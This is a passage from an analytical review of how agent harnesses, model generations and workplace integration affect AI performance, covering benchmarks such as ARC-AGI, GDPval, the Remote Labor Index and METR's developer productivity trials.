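A likely reason is that fixing an issue usually involves changing a few functions by a familiar routine, while writing a whole program leaves many more decisions to the agent. Hu and colleagues also point out that developers may have trained recent models specifically on issue repair, which has been a popular test for years. That would be the absorption the sceptics describe, but limited to the type of task that developers trained on. The gains on ProgramBench might shrink too once it gets as much attention. Hu and colleagues also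 switched off the models' extended reasoning, so some of what OpenCode added might disappear in normal use.

Older leaderboard results, now mainly of historical interest, show a clearer decline. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands led mini-SWE-agent by 13.60 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.47 points with its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. The lead shrank partly because the newer model made fewer errors in mini-SWE-agent, which left fewer to fix. But OpenHands also removed a smaller share of those errors, 16% compared with 29% for the older model.

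The same figures also support the claim that a harness can raise scores as much as a new generation of models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 66.4% in OpenHands, slightly more than the 64.9% that Claude 4 Sonnet scored in mini-SWE-agent. But Claude 4 Sonnet scored 70.4% in OpenHands, so the new model added 12.1 points in mini-SWE-agent, the minimal harness, and only 4.0 points in OpenHands, the full one. If the gains from the harness and the model had simply added together, Claude 4 Sonnet would have scored 78.5% in OpenHands, about 8 points more than it did.

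### Thirty-five releases of one harness

Harness developers also keep improving their products, so the gain from a harness could grow over time even if the model stayed the same. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding harness made for the Qwen models, with the same model on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

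The share of tasks solved showed no statistically significant improvement across releases, and some early releases did better than later ones. The later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. Releases with many new features tended to solve more tasks but cost more, while those that mainly fixed bugs cost more without solving more.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues traced the declines most often to changes in how the harness communicates with the model and manages context. The changes behind every decline they describe in detail had passed the project's automatic tests, which check whether the software runs correctly but not whether the agent solves tasks. Updates often install automatically, and users who notice worse results tend to blame the model.

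This is fairly strong evidence that ordinary product development doesn't steadily get more out of a fixed model. But with 50 tasks, each worth 2 points, the study could have missed a slow gain of a few points. It also covers only one harness and tests it on issue repair, where Hu and colleagues found the least benefit from complexity. Some harness work goes into security and extensions, which help users but shouldn't be expected to raise a test score.

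### A harness on ARC-AGI-2, and the models that followed

The ARC-AGI benchmarks make it possible to follow a single harness gain over time. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles suit a harness with a verifier, because the harness can test a proposed rule on the example pairs before submitting an answer.

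In late 2025, the start-up Poetiq released such a harness, which has the model propose a solution, checks it and prompts the model to improve it. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report that they verified the result Google's Gemini 3 Pro achieved with this harness. The table compares this result with the scores of later models that did not use the harness.

| Date | Model | Poetiq's harness | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
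|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | No | 31% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 54% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | No | 52.9% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | No | 90.4% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | No | 95.8% |

The harness added 23 points and raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Within weeks, GPT-5.2 almost matched the result at $1.90 per puzzle, according to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*. Its predecessor, GPT-5.1, had scored 17.6%, so the change of model added 35 points.

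Poetiq's harness also worked with the new model, GPT-5.2. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that by 25 December the combination had scored 75% at under $8 per puzzle. That result is less certain, because it comes from the public puzzles rather than the ones ARC Prize holds back. Poetiq also had to adjust its prompt and code for the new model, but the harness seems to have kept much of its value through one change of models. A few generations later it had little left to add, because ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *Results* list scores above 90% without it.

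Part of the models' progress may come from practice on this kind of puzzle. When ARC Prize tested an earlier Google model, Gemini 3 Deep Think, its reasoning referred to the colours that ARC assigns to its numbers, although nothing in the prompt mentioned ARC or colours. Chollet and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the training data contained a lot of ARC material. Models are unlikely to get similar practice on a company's own unusual task, so a harness built for it might stay useful for longer.

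### The next benchmark in the series

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grid puzzles with small games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize deliberately used a plain harness, and leading models scored very low. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low scores partly to two features of that harness. It deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

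The next model still benefited from these settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on unpublished games, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting scored 62.7% in the plain harness and 98.6% in one that kept the model's reasoning and used compaction. At its low setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. The better harness also cost less to run. These are some of the largest harness effects anyone has measured on a leading model, but they are little evidence of untapped ability in ordinary use, because ChatGPT and Codex already use both settings.

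Other developers had reached similar scores earlier with more elaborate harnesses. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists three harnesses from July 2026 that scored 99% to 100% on the public games, when the best model in ARC Prize's own tests scored 30.2% on the unpublished games. In one of the three, a coding agent writes a Python simulation of the game, checks it and uses it to plan moves. The developers reported these scores themselves, and the list does not name the models they used. A harness of this type had therefore already let its users do what the next model could do with only its usual memory settings.

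When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, the model wrote its own maze solver, planners and programs for tracking the state of each game. It seems to have learned in training the strategy that people had previously built into harnesses, but it still needed somebody to provide a place to run code.

### Training a model inside its harness

Astra depended so heavily on two settings because OpenAI trains its models with them. During this training, the model attempts many tasks inside a harness, a verifier scores the results, and the training adjusts the weights to make successful actions more likely. Besides how to solve problems, the model learns the names of the tools, the format for calling them and what information the harness keeps. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) tests leading models in their makers' harnesses for this reason.

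What a model learns this way may not carry over to another harness. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues (2026) in which models trained on recordings from one harness scored up to 29 points lower in another. Models without that training varied far less between harnesses.

*CoTrace* (2026) reports that training made a model much worse in a harness from other developers. With mini-SWE-agent, the model solved 34.7% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite before training on example runs and only 24.7% afterwards. The trained model solved 35.0% in the harness that the researchers had developed alongside it. The main symptom was finishing without submitting any change to the code, which the trained model did on 155 issues in mini-SWE-agent and 64 in its own harness. Further training by reinforcement learning raised its score in mini-SWE-agent to 36.7%.

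Changing the model and the harness together can also hurt performance. *JoMoHa* (2026) describes a training run that alternated between improving a model and improving its harness, on household tasks in a text-based game. Between an earlier and a later version of the model, success without the harness fell from 82.5% to 48.0%, so the model itself had become less capable. The older harness could also make the later model less effective. In one task, the model finished in 14 turns without the harness but reached the 50-turn limit with it, because the harness failed to record that an object was already clean.

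Training can also make a model less dependent on one harness. Polar, a method from Li and colleagues, applies reinforcement learning to a model inside existing products. The same model gained only 0.6 points in Qwen Code, its maker's harness, but 22.6 points in Codex, which it presumably knew much less well. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training models across many harnesses particularly strengthened the skills they need to keep working when the harness changes.

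Leading models already seem fairly flexible, since METR found no clear advantage for Claude Code or Codex over its own simpler harnesses. Smaller models with narrow training lose the most, and a better harness from another developer could make their results worse.

### Harnesses that AI designs

If a harness has to change with every model, it matters how much work each redesign takes. Several research systems now have AI do this work. In the *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), a coding agent edits its own code, including its tools and the way it organises its work. The system keeps an archive of the resulting agents and picks some of them as parents for the next round, so an agent that scores poorly now can still lead to a good one later.

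*Meta-Harness* (2026) uses a coding agent to improve the harness of a separate agent. The coding agent reads the code, the records of past runs and the scores of earlier harnesses, then writes new ones for a model whose weights stay fixed, according to *HERO* (2026). It can change the prompts, the memory, the order of steps and the way the model checks its work. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) reports that, on a text-classification task, this method found a harness that was more accurate than several standard methods and used less text.

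Harness gains do not always carry over to another model. *AutoSaddler* (2026) compared three automatic methods for designing harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 first designed and used the harnesses, and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 then ran in the same harnesses on GAIA2, a test of general assistant tasks. Haiku scored 30.0% in the default harness and 30.2% in the one from Meta-Harness, so no gain carried over. It scored 35.6% in AutoSaddler's own harness, a gain larger than the variation between runs.

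*Reinforcement Building* (2026) moved harnesses between models from different developers. The table shows how each harness changed a model's success rate on a set of software security tasks, compared with the basic harness.

| Harness built for | Model that used it | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-31B | +32.2 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | Gemma-4-31B | +24.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Nemotron-3.5 | −3.0 |
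| Muse-Glimmer-30B | GPT-OSS-120B | −12.2 |

The harness built for Muse-Glimmer contained general procedures for repairing software. Gemma lacked these procedures, which would explain why the harness helped it so much, although they evidently hindered GPT-OSS. *HarnessNet* (2026) found better transfer in a simpler setting. A harness developed with one small model on the text-based household tasks helped two other models, including one from a different developer, about as much as it helped the first. All three models failed most of the tasks on their own, so they may have needed the same basic help.

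Gains also transfer only partly to new tasks. In the *Beyond Final Scores* experiment, about half of the gain from an automatically designed harness carried over to similar tasks, and there was no clear gain on unrelated ones. On some tasks, harness changes don't help at all. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), AI agents tried to improve a weak coding agent. Changing only its harness raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 32.9% to 38.0%, but left it at 8.9% on Terminal-Bench. An AI agent that could also change the training raised the SWE-bench Verified score to 51.7% without changing the harness. On Terminal-Bench, changing both the training and the harness raised the score to 22.4%.

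None of these experiments took a harness designed for one leading model and ran it unchanged on that model's successor. The move from Opus to Haiku was to a weaker model, and a harness that corrects a weak model's mistakes may well hold back a strong one. Poetiq's move from Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-5.2 comes closest, but it had to adjust its harness.

A harness doesn't have to carry over to the next model if it is easy to rebuild. *Reinforcement Building* needed only a few hundred practice runs for each model, which a company could repeat whenever it upgrades. Each rebuild could then capture whatever a harness can still add to the new model. But the method needs practice tasks that a computer can score, so it is of little use for work such as the Leeds note.

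## Tests on paid work: single tasks and whole projects

No program can score an office assignment such as the Leeds note, so researchers have to pay people to judge how well AI does it. Several teams have built tests of this kind from work that professionals are paid to do. Most of these tests give the agent a clear request and all the files it needs, which seldom happens in an ordinary office. If a model does well, it could already do that work for anyone who supplied the context, and only an integration gap remains. If it does badly even then, the harness or the model must be lacking something.

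### Single tasks: GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a typical one takes an expert about seven hours (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). One task is to prepare a price quote from a spreadsheet as an account manager at a medical equipment company, following international standards that the agent must look up.

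For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation compared the model's work with a human professional's, without being told which was which, and chose the better one or declared a tie. In October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of the time. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026 (60% wins and 14% ties). The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) was still running newer models on GDPval tasks in September, but it compares models only with each other, so its results can't show how many more tasks they now win against people.

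Experts often disagree about this kind of work. Two graders gave the same verdict 71% of the time, and when other experts re-rated tasks GPT-5 had lost, 23% of their ratings favored the model's work. They most often rated the work usable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings called it bad or worse, including about 3% that called it catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis.

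Even good work takes time to review. The 220 tasks took experts 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's attempt took 109. GPT-5 won 39% of the time and needed about 4.5 minutes per attempt. An expert who reviews one attempt and redoes the job if it falls short therefore needs, on average,

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes.

That is only 1.12 times as fast as the expert working alone, although the model by itself was 90 times as fast. A model that worked at the same speed and won 60% of the time would make the expert about 1.5 times as fast, and one that always won would make the expert 3.6 times as fast. GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, would have slowed the expert down. These figures are calculations, not measurements of people using AI, and they leave out the harm from a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses.

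### The same tasks with less explanation

GDPval requests are unusually thorough, and often specify where to find a figure in the files, how to approach the problem and what the finished document should look like. Patwardhan and colleagues rewrote the requests without much of this guidance, which cut them to 42% of their original length on average. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter versions, mainly because it had trouble working out the context.

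This is the most direct comparison of supplied and unsupplied context. People often use "missing context" to mean both missing information and missing directions for using it. Here GPT-5 lacked only the directions, because it still had the reference files. A better model, or a harness with notes from earlier jobs, might work out those directions. A missing fact, such as the York transfer, still has to come from somebody who knows it.

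APEX-Agents, a set of 480 tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law, is closer to real office work. Its folders contain unrelated projects and duplicate files, and the agent has to decide what matters. Opus 4.6 had the best score in February 2026, at 30%. The clutter can explain only part of this low score, because the test's creators also made the tasks harder on purpose. Brand and Burnham suspect that the harness lowered the score too, because it gave the model 79 tools to manage, many of them just wrappers for software that the model already knew how to use.

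None of these tests lets the agent ask a question. A human who gets a vague request can ask the client to clarify it, and a harness could let the model do the same, so a low score on a vague request may understate what the model could do in practice.

### Whole projects: the Remote Labor Index

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) consists of 240 freelance projects, most from the online marketplace Upwork. The researchers bought past work from freelancers, including the client's brief, the input files and the finished product. The projects include architecture, animation and data analysis. They took the freelancers 29 hours on average, though half took less than 11.5 hours. The average price was $633.

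Three evaluators compare each AI result with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time in the first round, but high agreement was to be expected because almost all the AI results failed. Two people who each accepted 3% of the work at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI results become more complex.

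The table shows how the best results have changed. The number of projects is calculated from the published rate.

| Date | Model or agent | Projects completed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 6 | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 17.9% |
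| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 51 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 99 | 41.3% |

The November figures come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Clark (2026) reported 16.1% for Fable 5 in *Import AI 464* when the July results appeared, slightly above the figure now listed.

The harness improved along with the models. At first, agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the July set-up, in which agents ran in Claude Code or Codex. They had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a way to operate them on screen. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes.

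The July results give only the combined effect of all this, but they roughly limit how much the harness could have added. The rate rose by about 4 points from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, when both the model and the harness changed. Unless the newer model was worse, the new harness probably added no more than a few points for models of that strength. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 ran in the same kind of harness, and Fable 5 completed 18 more projects, a difference of 2.5 standard errors. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50, but mainly because its tokens cost more.

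Fable 5.2's 20-point lead over the next-best model is larger than the entire rise of the previous year, from 2.5% to 21.3%. If the November models ran in similar harnesses, most of that lead came from the model itself. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 checks its own work and directs subagents to improve results in a loop. In July, much of this had been done outside the model, by the critic. This may be another case of a model learning in training to do what a harness used to do.

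### Code that a maintainer would merge

Freelance projects can fail for many reasons at once. Coding benchmarks leave fewer possible reasons, because the agent can access the whole software project and works with plain text files. Coding agents have long been able to write changes that pass automated tests, but a project's maintainers may still reject them for ignoring its conventions or making the code harder to maintain.

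Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) set out in *Introducing FrontierCode* to measure whether maintainers would merge an agent's change into their project. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that each task consists of a project and one issue to fix. The result is checked with hidden tests and against a list of criteria that the maintainers wrote, covering correct behaviour, style and the project's conventions.

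In June 2026, Fable 5 scored 29.3% on FrontierCode and 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, which only checks whether the tests pass, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% and 69.2%. FrontierCode's stricter standard can't explain the whole gap between the two benchmarks, because its tasks are also harder. On FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition released in October, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, compared with 32.4% for Fable 5.1 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Supplying all the code is therefore not enough to get professional-quality work, although newer models are improving quickly.

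### From raw data to a scientific conclusion

*SciWorkBench* applies a similar idea to laboratory science. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) collected 647 candidate tasks in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, and kept 98. In one task, the agent receives more than a hundred files of measurements on ruthenium catalysts and has to decide which of five explanations best accounts for why some catalysts last longer than others. It has to choose its own method of analysis.

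The best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, averaged 57.38 out of 100, and Opus 5 in Claude Code averaged 57.31. These scores are average marks against experts' criteria, not the percentage of tasks completed. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex also did the marking. The marking was blind, but it could still have favoured answers that resembled the agent's own.

Four models ran in both harnesses. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 14 points higher in Claude Code, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 15 points higher in Codex. There were few repeated runs, so some of these differences could be chance. Still, a poor match between model and harness seems to matter for scientific work, as it does for coding.

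The failures point more to the models. Agents often knew the relevant science but chose a procedure that didn't suit the data, much as Claude Code often chose the wrong approach in Agents' Last Exam. They also had trouble combining evidence from numbers, text and images. A harness could supply a laboratory's standard procedure, but the agent would still have to recognise when that procedure didn't suit the data.

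### Why projects failed more often than tasks

In February 2026, the best model won or tied 74% of GDPval tasks, while the best agent completed 4% of the freelance projects. This gap has probably narrowed a great deal since then, but the reasons for it show what kind of improvement was needed.

Missing context explains little of it. The Remote Labor Index, like GDPval, supplies the brief and the input files, which came from the freelancers who did the work. Giving the agent more documents would therefore not have made most of the failed projects succeed. Context matters much more for work inside a company, which neither test measures well because both leave out tasks that depend on talking to colleagues or clients.

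File formats and tools explain more. GDPval mostly asks for text and office documents, while the freelance projects often need video, 3D models or technical drawings. In the 2025 tests, 17.6% of the AI results had corrupted or unusable files. A better harness can fix many such faults. On GDPval, a longer prompt with instructions for checking documents removed the black squares that had spoiled more than half of GPT-5's PDFs, and cut the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors from 86% to 64%. But Brand and Burnham report that Opus 4.5 completed only about 4% of the freelance projects, even though it already had much more software and time than the first agents.

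The type of work seems to be a bigger obstacle for agents than its length. GPT-5 and the other models in the first GDPval tests did best on tasks of up to two hours and worse on longer ones, but on the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall as projects got longer. The Center for AI Safety notes that agents finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, yet fail at quick jobs such as transcribing music. More time won't help with transcription if the agent can't hear the notes correctly. The original one-hour limit was an exception, but it was a fault in the harness and easy to fix.

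Poor quality was the most common problem in the 2025 projects, found in 45.6% of results. Some drawings were made of simple shapes and looked like a child's. By July 2026 the faults were subtler. Fable 5's design for an engagement ring looked far better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were too crude for a professional jeweller. A harness can give the model a written standard, such as a company's style guide, but drawing well and noticing that a prong looks wrong depend mostly on the model. The rate nearly doubled from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 in the same kind of harness.

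Many agents also handed in work without checking it properly. Some submitted an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes, an error a harness could catch by measuring the video's length. With the longer prompt, GPT-5 looked at images of its own documents in 97% of GDPval runs, up from 15%, and its win rate rose by 5 points. This elicitation gap is small compared with the rise between model generations.

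A harness can make an agent check its work, but the model still has to recognize what is wrong. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom in 3D and produce realistic pictures of it. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. A reviewer would have to open the 3D file to find this out. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge to do this kind of inspection and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on work by earlier AI models. The judge then accepted 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, while people accepted 8.3%. People had therefore rejected at least 56% of the projects the judge accepted.

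The critic in the July harness probably has the same weakness, since it also relies on a model to operate the software and judge the result. It may also have made the judge's task harder, if agents had already revised their work until it satisfied a similar reviewer. SciWorkBench's agents, which had no critic, made a related mistake. They checked that their code ran and the files existed, but not whether the result made scientific sense. More rounds of review can catch a missing file or a broken link, but until models get better at judging the work itself, a person still has to inspect it before it goes to a client.

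## Experiments with AI tools in the workplace

The tests on paid work assessed what an agent produced by itself. In an ordinary job, somebody has to explain the task to the AI, wait for the answer, check it and fix it, and a colleague may have to approve the result. Workplace experiments measure this whole process. Researchers randomly choose who may use an AI tool, or which tasks it may be used for, and compare how much people get done with and without it.

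A workplace experiment tests the model, harness, user and procedure together, so a disappointing result doesn't show which of them caused it. Suppose the company with the Leeds office gives an AI agent to half of its finance managers, who then finish their budget notes only 10% sooner. The model may be bad at explaining overspends, the agent may be unable to open the ledger, or every note may wait a week for the same committee. To isolate the effect of integration, the company would have to give all the managers the same model and vary only their training, the approval steps or the agent's access to the ledger. The field experiments that *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) reviews compare having AI with not having it, so they don't isolate that effect.

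### Code completion and customer support

The early experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Most tested code completion, in which a tool suggests the next few lines as a programmer types. Cui and colleagues combined the results of three experiments involving 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers who had the tool completed 26.08% more tasks, according to *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), and the less experienced ones gained most. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

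The effect also varied between companies. Another paper by Cui and colleagues, cited in *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), found that the weekly number of pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) rose by 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and by 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture. Both ranges are below the combined figure of 26%, so the result evidently depends on the measure and the analysis as well as the company.

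Counts of pull requests or lines of code can rise without any extra work getting done. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, point out that a developer with AI may split one change into several pull requests or write longer code that does the same thing. They also doubt a well-known laboratory result, in which developers with AI wrote a web server 55.8% faster. The server was very basic, the developers could see the tests it had to pass, and the model's training data probably included many similar programs.

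The best-known early study outside programming is by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, who measured how an AI assistant affected the productivity of customer-support staff. Productivity rose by 14% to 15% on average and by 34% among novices, according to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026). The assistant may have supplied knowledge that experienced staff already had. If so, a company with mostly new staff would gain much more from the same tool than one with mostly experienced staff.

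None of these studies tested agents. The tools completed code or answered questions, and a person did the rest.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

METR ran its first trial between February and June 2025, when code editors had begun to include agents. Sixteen developers each worked on an open-source project they had contributed to for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards for new contributions. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

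Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then decided whether the developer could use AI for that job. Because the developers had defined the jobs before the draw, splitting work into smaller pieces could not make AI look productive. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor. They reported their own working time, including time spent on changes that reviewers requested.

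The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The table compares the measured result with what people expected and what the developers believed afterwards.

| Estimate | Effect of allowing AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' belief after the study | −20% |
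| Measured | +19% |

For a job that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers thought they needed 80 minutes with it, but they needed 119. Although they misjudged the effect of AI, their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times, at about 0.6.

The 19% estimate of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. It corrects for a difference in difficulty between the groups, since the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. A simple comparison of average times, without this correction, gives 34%.

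### Where the time went

Screen recordings show that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Reviewing and cleaning up its output took 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%.

Those two shares come to about 15 of the 119 minutes in the example. An assistant that did the same part of the job instantly and without mistakes would cut the total to about 104 minutes, still no better than working without AI. To save much time, the AI would have to take over more of the job.

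Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers expected too much of AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI's output was unreliable, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. The trial was too small to confirm any of them. Only the lack of unwritten knowledge is mainly a problem of context, like the missing note about the York transfer, and writing that knowledge down could partly solve it. Unreliable output depends more on the model, although checks in the harness can help.

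In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes losing time to small, avoidable problems: nothing signalled that the AI had finished, and it kept breaking the same simple style rules. Cursor turned out to have a bell for finished prompts, and stored instructions could have prevented many of the style errors. The developer expected these fixes to save a lot of time but had not yet measured their effect.

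More practice might not have helped much. The developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, and those who had used it before the trial slowed down about as much as those who had not. Better elicitation might have helped, since the developers had the model produce relatively little text per task. In early tests on some of the same projects, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet without human help often got the main function right but left out documentation and tests or broke style rules. A harness could catch some of those omissions.

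### When developers won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. It covered more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, and many developers now used agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reported in February that allowing AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers the cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so neither result clearly shows that AI changed the time tasks took.

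METR considers both estimates unreliable, mainly because a growing number of developers refused to take part if they had to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

For example, a hypothetical developer has ten tasks that take equally long by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three, for an average saving of 27.5%. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, METR would measure a saving of 5%.

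Other problems may have distorted the results. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some developers were less likely to finish the tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the tasks that take longest by hand, the remaining ones make work without AI look faster than it is. Task times were also hard to measure when developers worked on something else while an agent ran.

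METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models materially speed up work. This is reasonable, but it depends more on interviews and the likely direction of the bias than on the measured times. The refusals are weaker evidence of speed than they look, because some participants in the 2025 trial said that working with AI took less effort, and people may refuse to give up a tool for that reason even if it saves them no time.

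Even a reliable measurement of the speed-up would not show how much of it came from integration, because the models, the harnesses and the developers' habits all changed between the two trials. METR is considering new designs, such as running shorter experiments with higher pay, or assigning each developer to use AI on every task or on none. The second design would stop developers from holding back individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

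### Felt gains and measured gains

Surveys avoid the problem of refusal, but they measure only what people believe. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, half of whom regularly used Claude Code, how AI affected their work. The median estimates were that AI made them 3 times as fast and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question about value was worded.

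AI can speed up tasks by more than it increases the value of someone's work, because it changes which tasks people choose. A researcher might use it to build an interactive chart in ten minutes that would have taken two days by hand. But without AI the researcher wouldn't have made the chart at all, and it may add little to the project.

Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was running. Participants in that trial believed AI had cut their time by 20%, which would make them 1.25 times as fast. They actually took 19% longer, which is about 0.84 times their normal speed. If people in 2026 still overestimated the effect by the same factor, a reported doubling would be a real gain of about 1.3 times. The error may have changed, though, and METR knows of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that measured both beliefs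 and results for the same people.

METR has other reasons to think the answers are too high. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. Seven people put the gain at 10 times or more on at least two of the questions about value. METR could inspect the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, so keen users may be overrepresented.

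### More code, but not always more finished work

Evidence on agents in 2026 often comes from records of everyday work rather than experiments. These records cover far more people, but companies and developers that adopt agents early may differ from others in many ways.

CircleCI, which sells software that tests and releases code automatically, analysed 28 million automated runs. According to O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck*, the number of runs rose by 59%, while the median team made 7% fewer changes to the main version of its software. The share of successful builds fell to 70.8%, the lowest in five years. A few very active teams may account for most of the increase in runs, so the typical team did not necessarily write much more code. Still, the figures suggest that a lot of new code is held up before it reaches users.

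Review is a likely bottleneck. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tracked a company with a "2x mandate" and reached the conclusion in its title. An agent that writes code in minutes saves little time if the change then waits two days for a colleague's approval. That would be an integration gap, which the company could close by changing how it reviews code. But if reviewers are slow because the code contains subtle mistakes, the model is partly the cause.

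*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites similar evidence from studies that look beyond a single company. Song and colleagues found that open-source projects with an AI assistant received more contributions but also needed more coordination. Demirer and colleagues found more new applications in software marketplaces, without a matching rise in total application use.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* states its result in its title, and criticises earlier comparisons of agents for mixing up the effects of the model, the tool and the person. If models with better scores don't lead to more finished work, something else may be limiting output, as one would expect if the integration gap is large. Alternatively, the scores may measure skills that developers rarely need.

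### The same tool with different people

Some studies come closer to isolating the effect of integration because they compare different users of the same kind of tool. Researchers at Harvard Business School gave 78 workers AI for tasks outside their own field. O'Reilly reports that the AI helped everyone equally in coming up with ideas, but that workers whose skills were far from the task's field did 13% worse than experts in that field at carrying them out. Access to the tool was therefore not enough, and a company might gain more by giving it to the right people than to everyone.

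A case in scientific software, which *The Customer Is the Builder* takes from Nguyen (2026), suggests why. A physicist supervising a coding agent noticed that one of its calculations was physically invalid, although it had passed the numerical tests. Somebody without training in physics would probably have accepted the result. This is only one case, but it fits the results on whole projects, where agents often failed to notice that their own work was wrong.

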